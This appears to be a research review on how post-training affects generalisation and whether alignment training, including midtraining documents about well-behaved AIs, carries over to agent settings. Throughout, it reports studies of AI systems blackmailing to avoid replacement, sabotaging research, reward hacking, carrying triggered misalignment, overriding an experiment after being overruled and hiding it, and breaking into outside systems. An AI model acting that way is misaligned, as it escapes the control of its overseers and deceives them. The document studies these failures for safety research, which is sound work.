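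SFT can also limit forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network labels that required the least possible change, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT on answers produced by reinforcement learning also reduces forgetting. But the paper found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which would account for about 27% of the variation, so divergence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

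It is also unclear how much of Chu and colleagues' results this explains, because remembering old skills is different from coping with new rules. In Andreassen and colleagues' experiment, preserving an old skill did not improve effective robustness. Lin and colleagues found that penalising distance from the starting model during SFT helped with new instructions, but less than varying the instructions did.

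### New combinations of familiar parts

Models can also generalise by combining familiar parts in new ways. A model that has learned "jump twice" and "turn left" separately should be able to follow "jump twice and turn left". Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four benchmarks that test this ability, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

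Reinforcement learning did better than SFT on all four, though most of the gains were only a few points. The largest gain was on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training. On these, the Llama model's accuracy was 11.9% with SFT and between 18.5% and 23.4% with reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. As in Chu and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning began from a model that had already had some SFT.

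Most of this advantage disappeared when the models had ten attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct for 23.8% of the longer commands after SFT and for 23.8% to 24.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, as the RLHF objective would suggest. After SFT, the models' mistakes contained more phrases common in the training data. A user who sees only one answer still benefits from reinforcement learning, but there is little sign that it gave the model a new ability to combine parts.

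### Size and post-training together

All of these experiments compare training methods at one model size or a few similar sizes. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) compares base and post-trained models across a wide range of sizes. Whenever a model is about to start a new word, the test blocks its most probable token, so the model has to continue from the second most probable one. In mathematics word problems, this forces the model to express its reasoning another way.

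They report retention, which is performance with blocking as a share of normal performance. If a model normally solves 80 problems out of 100 and solves 40 with blocking, its retention is 50%. Two sizes of Llama gave these results:

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14% | 36% |
| Post-trained model | 16% | 75% |

Post-training added 2 points of retention to the smaller model and 39 to the larger one, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between size and post-training. Going from the small base model to the large post-trained one raises retention by 61 points. Size accounts for 22 of those points (36%) if it is increased first, but 59 (97%) if post-training comes first. It is more accurate to say that size alone adds 22 points, post-training alone adds 2, and the remaining 37 appear only when a model has both.

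An experiment at only one of the two sizes would not have shown this interaction. Howe and colleagues found a similar dependence when they studied attacks, where size helped much more consistently in models with safety training.

Other model families show the interaction less clearly. In Qwen2.5, post-training made no difference at 0.5 billion parameters, where retention was 6% with or without it. It raised retention by 40 points at 7 billion parameters (from 8% to 48%), 34 at 32 billion and 46 at 72 billion. Post-training therefore helped only above some minimum model size, and its benefit did not grow steadily beyond that. When the model's eight most preferred tokens were blocked instead of just the first, the gain did grow, from less than 30 points at 7 billion parameters to 61 at 32 billion.

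Post-training helped OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 at sizes where it had not helped Llama. It raised retention from 15% to 45% in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and from 25% to 90% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The size at which post-training starts to help therefore differs by family, and Kamijo and colleagues suspect that the post-training recipes cause the difference.

The pattern appeared on mathematics problems but not on factual questions, where post-training made little difference to retention in any family. Blocking tokens is also an artificial test, so the interaction may not appear when real users ask unfamiliar questions. The Llama result is the least certain, because the 70-billion-parameter figures come from a single run on 100 problems, and there are no measurements between 8 and 70 billion parameters to show where the change happens.

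## Does aligned behaviour taught before post-training survive it?

Developers also want fine-tuning to preserve good behaviour, which accuracy tests do not measure. Some now add documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining or midtraining, hoping they will shape how a model behaves in situations its post-training did not cover. These can still influence a model after post-training, but in experiments so far their influence is strongest on tests that resemble the documents, and a small number of conflicting examples can undo it.

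### Pretraining as a prior

When a prompt asks a base model to play an AI assistant, the model imitates the AI systems described in its training text, including those in science fiction and in research papers on deceptive machines. Tice and colleagues define the alignment prior as the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) start from the similar view that post-training assembles the assistant from characters the model can already imitate.

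Bayes' rule shows why such a prior could matter after post-training. Suppose A is an assistant that accepts being shut down, and B is one that chats in exactly the same way but resists shutdown. Then

odds of A to B after post-training = odds before × P(post-training data | A) / P(post-training data | B)

If the post-training data are ordinary conversations, A and B predict them equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Pretraining then determines what the model does when someone tries to shut it down. Neural networks follow this rule only roughly, if at all, but it captures the claim that a model falls back on pretraining where post-training gave no guidance.

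Tice and colleagues cite work on "alignment elasticity", which found that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. If so, those tendencies could matter even for behaviour that post-training covered.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues tested the idea with their four 6.9-billion-parameter models, which differ in their training text about AI. Each had 500 billion tokens of pretraining and another 50 billion of midtraining. For the filtered version, they used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the pretraining documents and replaced them with more of the remaining text.

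For two other versions, language models wrote nearly 15 million documents, such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each document describes an AI facing a high-stakes choice and explains why it took the good or the bad option. The researchers based the documents on 2,671 of their test questions, with about 2,800 documents per question for each option. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

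Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Text about AI | Questions used to write the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus about 1% on misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus about 1% on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to make a model behave worse, since removing it lowered both rates. But adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, while the filtered model was trained on hardly any text about such decisions.

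Both models went through the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, given a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25.

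This is good evidence that the effect can survive post-training, but this post-training did little that could have overridden it. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and other ways an AI might escape control. Tice and colleagues say this mismatch is why the model trained on good documents often became slightly worse during post-training.

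The model trained on the bad documents ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad documents late in training instead, the harm lasted through post-training.

Good documents also worked when added late in training. One version of the model was trained on 500 million tokens of them, about a tenth of the usual amount, in a final stage of continued pretraining. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

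The test's main weakness is that even the textbook questions are fairly close to the documents, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. Each version also came from a single pretraining run.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of these documents on a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on 340 million about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

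The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, partly because all three chose the good option much more often.

The pattern did not hold on seven chat tests, which included deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT and a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. The copy given good documents and the copy given bad ones scored about the same on five of the tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every test. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour more quickly from reinforcement learning.

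The documents made no significant difference to the three copies' average scores on agent tests, which measured whether a model secretly broke rules, underperformed on purpose or cheated on impossible coding tasks. The copy with good documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain why their results seem to clash:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
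|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, or only near the end | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Documents of one kind | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, mainly for chat | SFT and reinforcement learning, mainly for reasoning |
| Safety training | About 150,000 SFT examples and 26,000 DPO pairs | None |
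| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The studies disagree mostly because they used different tests. The same OpenAI copies differed on the original questions but hardly at all on the agent tests. Tice and colleagues ran no agent tests because their models were too small to handle them. Both studies found the effect on the questions they share, but nobody knows whether Tice and colleagues' models would have behaved better as agents.

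The training stage and the number of tokens are weaker explanations. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from 500 million tokens near the end of training, which is close to what OpenAI used. But OpenAI's model was more capable and may have trained on far more ordinary text, so the documents may have been a much smaller share of its training data. OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may not have been enough and that adding them earlier might work better.

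Reasoning training could explain why the gaps shrank even on the shared questions. On most of the chat tests, scores rose during reinforcement learning, and the rise was larger than any effect of the documents. This fits OpenAI's beneficial-trait study, which changed behaviour by intervening in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI left out safety training because it might hide the effect of the documents or add to it. But if a model needs post-training to connect its assistant role with the AIs in the documents, leaving out safety training would make the documents look less useful than they are. A fourth and fifth copy with safety training would have tested this.

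Geodesic Research, the organisation behind Tice and colleagues' study, now accepts that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when production post-training follows. Its researchers suspect that long reinforcement learning for agent tasks is a major source of misalignment. They have moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining, and plan to test whether a model that behaves well before reinforcement learning is less likely to develop bad behaviour during it.

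### When to introduce safety data

If early training shapes a model most deeply, developers should introduce safety data at the start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. They added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, along with conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, starting 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, or never. Until these were added, the models trained only on text that a classifier had judged safe.

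Starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models under ordinary use, both before and after instruction tuning. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, perhaps because it never learned what harmful content looks like. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless. After this, the model that had started at about 20% held up best.

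Starting at 0% was best with SafeBeam, a decoding method that relies on a tag the researchers had also inserted into harmful training text. SafeBeam keeps ten possible continuations of an answer and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, according to the model's predictions. Models trained with the tag from the beginning also separated safe and harmful text more clearly in their internal representations, which probably makes SafeBeam more accurate.

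An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. But if only quantity mattered, starting at 0% should have given the best result in every comparison, and it didn't. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a different problem from an AI choosing to deceive or blackmail someone.

### Reflections written into pretraining text

Removing harmful text may not be enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model may say that a particular drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but must refuse to name a drug that causes it. The researchers removed from pretraining every sentence that went from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it. After harmless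 fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the forbidden questions, apparently by reversing what it had learned. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly solved the problem but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Their alternative is to train the model to check its own output. They divide pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and add a verdict after each, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. The text stops after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there too. They add the same verdicts to the answers used in SFT. In the artificial world, this cut the rate of forbidden answers after fine-tuning to 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions.

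The researchers also tried the method on ordinary web text, with models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. To test whether pretraining contributed anything, they compared it with adding verdicts only in post-training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the model with verdicts only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. When an attacker fine-tuned both models on harmful answers, the post-training-only model soon stopped producing verdicts, while the other mostly kept producing them.

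This protection depends heavily on the model's provider. In these tests, the provider mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the attacker's data and made each answer begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning rose from 0% to 20.75%, and the rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. A company can take both measures if it offers fine-tuning through its own service, but not if it releases the model's parameters. In open models, the behaviour therefore does not survive a determined attack.

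Minder and colleagues wrote a different kind of reflection, in which an assistant comments on a passage in the first person, following a written constitution. They added these to about 10% of pretraining documents, which increased the amount of text by only 0.55%. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

Their design compares early and late training more cleanly than Sam and colleagues' does. The reflections were spread throughout pretraining for one model and confined to midtraining for another, but both models trained on exactly the same reflections and ordinary text. The early model chose risky actions about 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas about AI. Among smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

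Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early, possibly because their questions were closer to their documents. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas covered situations and values that their training did not target. The kind of text may also matter, since third-person reflections had little effect on how well the smaller models followed the constitution. Chance could account for part of the difference, though, because each version had only one training run.

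The early model did better on the dilemmas only when the post-training answers were written in the same voice as the reflections. With standard answers to the same prompts, the values from pretraining did not carry over to the assistant. This supports the idea that OpenAI's documents might have had a larger effect with suitable post-training, though neither study tested this directly.

Minder and colleagues then trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them became worse at following the constitution and handling the dilemmas, but the early models still did better than the others. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak. On one test, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

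### Model spec midtraining

Post-training examples often fit more than one motive, and the documents a model trains on beforehand can affect which one it adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed this in May 2026 with preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They wrote two specifications that explained the same preferences differently, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one of the specifications, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

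The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the documents must have caused the difference.

The documents might have had this effect without the cheese, simply by making one model more pro-American. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated

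interaction = (score with documents and cheese − score with cheese only) − (score with documents only − score with neither)

A positive result means the documents had more effect when the cheese conversations followed them. Of 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a strong interaction for American values (0.16) but none for affordability. The documents can therefore change what a model learns from fine-tuning, but they don't do so reliably.

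Li, Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They wrote a specification that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification. They then fine-tuned the models only on short conversations without tools.

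| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor this fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Here the effect reached agent tasks, unlike in OpenAI's experiment. One likely reason is that the documents explained the principles behind the fine-tuning examples, so the two stages reinforced each other, whereas OpenAI's documents were stories with no related post-training. The specification also dealt directly with self-preservation, which the test covered. Kutasov and colleagues apply a similar idea to Claude, using documents about its constitution and stories about AIs.

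The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed by a factor of 10 to 60. However, with up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions then scored close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

The content of the specification also mattered. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they instead explained the reasons for the rules.

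Documents can also influence which parts of a flawed dataset a model generalises from. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a special mode marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, with a prompt saying this mode was on. Without that prompt, the model misbehaved in 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model given the same fine-tuning but not the documents. It still showed harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

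The method did not work reliably in models with 30 or 550 billion parameters, though. O'Brien and colleagues also got equal or better results without midtraining, by using a fine-tuning prompt that explicitly told the model to give harmful advice.

### Conflicting examples and undemonstrated rules

Real post-training data are rarely as consistent as the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues examined what happens when a few examples favour the opposite behaviour, using an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter for sharing the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where both motives lead to the same choice.

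When the motives later conflicted, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the fine-tuning decisions (2%) favoured the cheaper crew, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still knew and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. If a cost-cutter were only 10% more likely than a charter-follower to make each of the 164 decisions, the decisions together would shift the odds in favour of a cost-cutter by a factor of 1.1^164, or about 6 million. A prior can determine the answer when the later data leave it open, but only an extremely strong prior could outweigh data that consistently favour another answer.

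The email-agent result was less fragile. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, the misalignment rate was 6% with the documents and 44% without them. Reversing 2% of the fine-tuning answers raised these rates to 31% and 65%, so the documents still helped. With 20% of the answers reversed, the rate with documents reached 67%, close to the model's starting rate. Qwen3 didn't lose the whole benefit until 80% of the answers were reversed.

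Documents also did little to teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses that can decide a choice. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two 53% of the time with training on the charter documents and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. This is a problem because the method is mainly meant to cover situations that developers cannot demonstrate.

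Most of these results come from single training runs in a simple fictional setting, and companies may have better methods than they have published. The type of post-training also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

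## Does alignment training reach situations unlike its own?

Developers can demonstrate good behaviour in only a small share of the situations a model will meet, but some alignment training carries over to situations that look quite different from those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated blackmail and sabotage in one set of tests by training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas. Other training has improved a model's behaviour in chat but not as an agent. How well training carries over seems to depend largely on whether the examples explain good behaviour and how much their settings vary.

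### Gaps in Claude 4's safety training

Gaps in chat-based safety training are one possible cause of the blackmail by Claude Opus 4. The safety training might also have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect.

When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their alignment training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the training had been rewarding bad behaviour, the rate should have risen.

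In a test where an AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 often did so when the scenario called the AI Claude, and more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude, so the training had less influence when the model played someone else.

This evidence is weaker against the idea of a side effect from other training, because the reinforcement learning in these experiments focused on alignment. The experiments therefore cannot show what long training on coding or other skills does to a model's behaviour.

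### Training on near-copies of the test

Training on situations like those in the tests reduced misalignment only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of its own responses in which it didn't take the unethical option. The average misalignment rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22% to 15%.

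That is a poor result for training on 30 million tokens of correct decisions in nearly the same situations. The researchers then produced the responses differently, by instructing the model to oppose deception, work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

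The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but it reasoned differently. In a response from the first set, an AI that diagnoses damaged ships declines to sabotage a rival after a long analysis of its own goals. In a response from the second set, an AI recognises that altering performance data would be falsification, calls the metric unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

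| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good decisions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

### Advice to users in ethical dilemmas

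In the advice conversations in the last row, which are training data, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, whereas in the test the AI itself has a dilemma and can act on it with tools.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to raise the 10% limit on how much of the network automated defences can affect without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to choose a new number. It suggests automating easily reversible measures first, keeping human approval for anything that could cause a serious blackout, and finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

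To build the dataset, Kutasov and colleagues divided Claude's constitution into sections and had Claude write difficult requests related to each one. Claude revised the requests, drafted answers and then rewrote the answers using the relevant section as a reference. Leaving out the request revisions made little difference (the misalignment rate was 2%), but leaving out the answer rewrites raised the rate to 19%, barely better than with no training.

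This comparison kept the kind of situation the same while changing the quality of the answers. It shows that conversations about dilemmas changed the model's behaviour as an agent only when the answers expressed the constitution's principles well. The experiments do not establish which part of a better answer matters most, since rewriting can change its tone, recommendation and reasoning at once.

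On a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour of the models compared. Training on near-copies of the test reduced misalignment on the test itself but not on the audit.

### Why success on the trained test can mislead

A test is useful when its scenarios stand in for many others that developers cannot check. Training on near-copies can break that link. If s is the share of risky situations that resemble the test, then

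overall misalignment rate = s × rate in situations like the test + (1 − s) × rate in other situations

Suppose that 1% of the situations a model encounters are like the test, and that it misbehaves in 20% of these and 20% of the rest. The test then gives the correct overall rate of 20%. If training eliminates misbehaviour only in situations like the test, the measured rate drops to zero and developers lose their warning sign, but the true overall rate is still 19.8%.

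Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been a milder case of this. Its training included near-copies of the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such near-copies.

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of up to 96%. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on near-copies of that test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave in other situations, and the later models' scores are more informative.

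A model can get a perfect score on a held-out test and still misbehave. If it misbehaves with probability q in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 runs would show no failures about 37% of the time. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help with scenarios the test leaves out.

New scenarios do reveal new failures. In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an agent's task was to run an experiment that would remove part of an AI model's ability to report on itself. The agent had already objected and been overruled. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

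The Claude result suggests that one part of good behaviour can transfer without another, since the model was open about its actions but still overrode the people in charge. The rates are a poor basis for ranking models, though, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Documents and stories

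Like Tice and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents and then gave them ordinary chat training. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was written to target blackmail or the other situations in the test.

Training on just 14 million tokens of stories reduced misalignment significantly. Training on a much larger mixture of constitutional documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the researchers increased the documents to 350 million tokens, so more might have lowered it further.

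Training on documents looks far less efficient than training on the advice conversations, but the two results are not directly comparable. The advice experiment started from Claude Sonnet 4, which already had safety training, and averaged results across three kinds of misbehaviour. The document experiment started from a base model and measured only blackmail.

Some of the stories narrate a character's thoughts as it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

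Models also learned the constitution's contents less well when the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat examples mainly teach an assistant how to respond. A model trained on unfamiliar claims in chat form might learn that assistants make things up.

A model could also memorise the constitution without adopting it. The experimental models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they absorbed more than the wording. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

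The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues gave this training to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents. The versions that behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterward. OpenAI, however, found that midtraining documents had little effect on results in chat and agent tests after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The type of training that follows may therefore affect whether the documents make a lasting difference.

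### From chat to agent tasks

Kutasov and colleagues tried a simpler change, making safety conversations look more like the settings in which agents work. They took training conversations where a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). They kept the user's message the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

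Mixing in conversations with added tools and changed system prompts had a small but significant effect: the model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Training that includes tools may stop a model from treating their presence as a sign that its chat rules no longer apply. The researchers made both changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a sharper divide between chat and agent tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code for research into detecting this kind of cheating.

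The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well again in chat but kept misbehaving in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training did better, which fits the result with unused tools.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's blackmail to a gap in safety training, but MacDiarmid and colleagues show that training for skills can itself create misalignment. Both can happen in one model, so filling the gap may not be enough if later training keeps rewarding cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace good rewards.

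### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of training on one kind of bad behaviour can produce other kinds. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AIs enslaving people or giving dangerous advice. The original model almost never did so.

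The fine-tuning data contained no such opinions or advice. Betley and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment. When they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear, even though the assistant's code was the same.

The context therefore mattered as much as the act. Secretly giving a user unsafe code suggests an assistant willing to harm people, while supplying a requested example for a class does not. MacDiarmid and colleagues got a similar result with cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

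Emergent misalignment can also stay hidden. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions too, but only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

### What makes training spread

One explanation for many of these results is that the same actions can teach a model different motives, as in the cheese experiment. Ethical reasoning in the examples, or the reason a user gives for a request, can narrow down which motive the model learns.

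The strongest evidence comes from experiments that keep the action roughly the same and change what it implies. When the good decisions in Claude's training data came with better reasoning, its misalignment rate fell to 3% instead of 15%. Training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the code had an innocent purpose. In OpenAI's beneficial-trait study, training on the same conversations helped only when the rewards favoured beneficial behaviour. These experiments support the explanation but do not show what happens inside the models. A model might learn the style of ethical reasoning without any lasting change in its goals.

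The variety of the training data helps determine where a model applies what it has learned. If every safety example is a chat, a rule that applies only to chats fits the data as well as one that applies everywhere. *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes two ways to widen the data, by adding new kinds of decisions and by placing the same decision in new contexts.

The paper compares alignment training with teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three to five tines, from many angles and in many materials, may still fail on a fork with six. Training on more angles would not help, because the number of tines changed. Similarly, adding tools to training chats may help a model refuse harmful requests as an agent, but it gives the model no direct practice in deciding whether to accept its own shutdown. The argument is plausible, but the paper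 reports no new experiments on alignment.

Alignment training can fail to carry over even to changes in wording or format that preserve meaning. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that such changes raised the rate of harmful responses from 13.3% to 74.3% in a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.3% to 43.0% in Gemini 3 Flash, while leaving the models' skills largely intact.

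The model that writes the example answers, called the teacher, can matter too. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini whose only post-training was SFT and which still resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test. They traced much of this behaviour to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not. The rest of the data evidently still carried some trace of the behaviour, although they could not identify the exact examples responsible.

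This may help explain why Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset had so little effect. They filtered out Claude Sonnet 4's bad decisions, but the remaining answers came from the same model that sometimes made them. The teacher cannot be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4 also wrote the much more successful advice dataset. Rewriting its answers with reference to the constitution made the difference there.

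Alignment training can carry over fairly well to new situations when it targets failures that developers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods for ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that training transfers between different tests of a known failure, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test.

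### Misbehaviour on real systems

Failures outside simulations are rare but important evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

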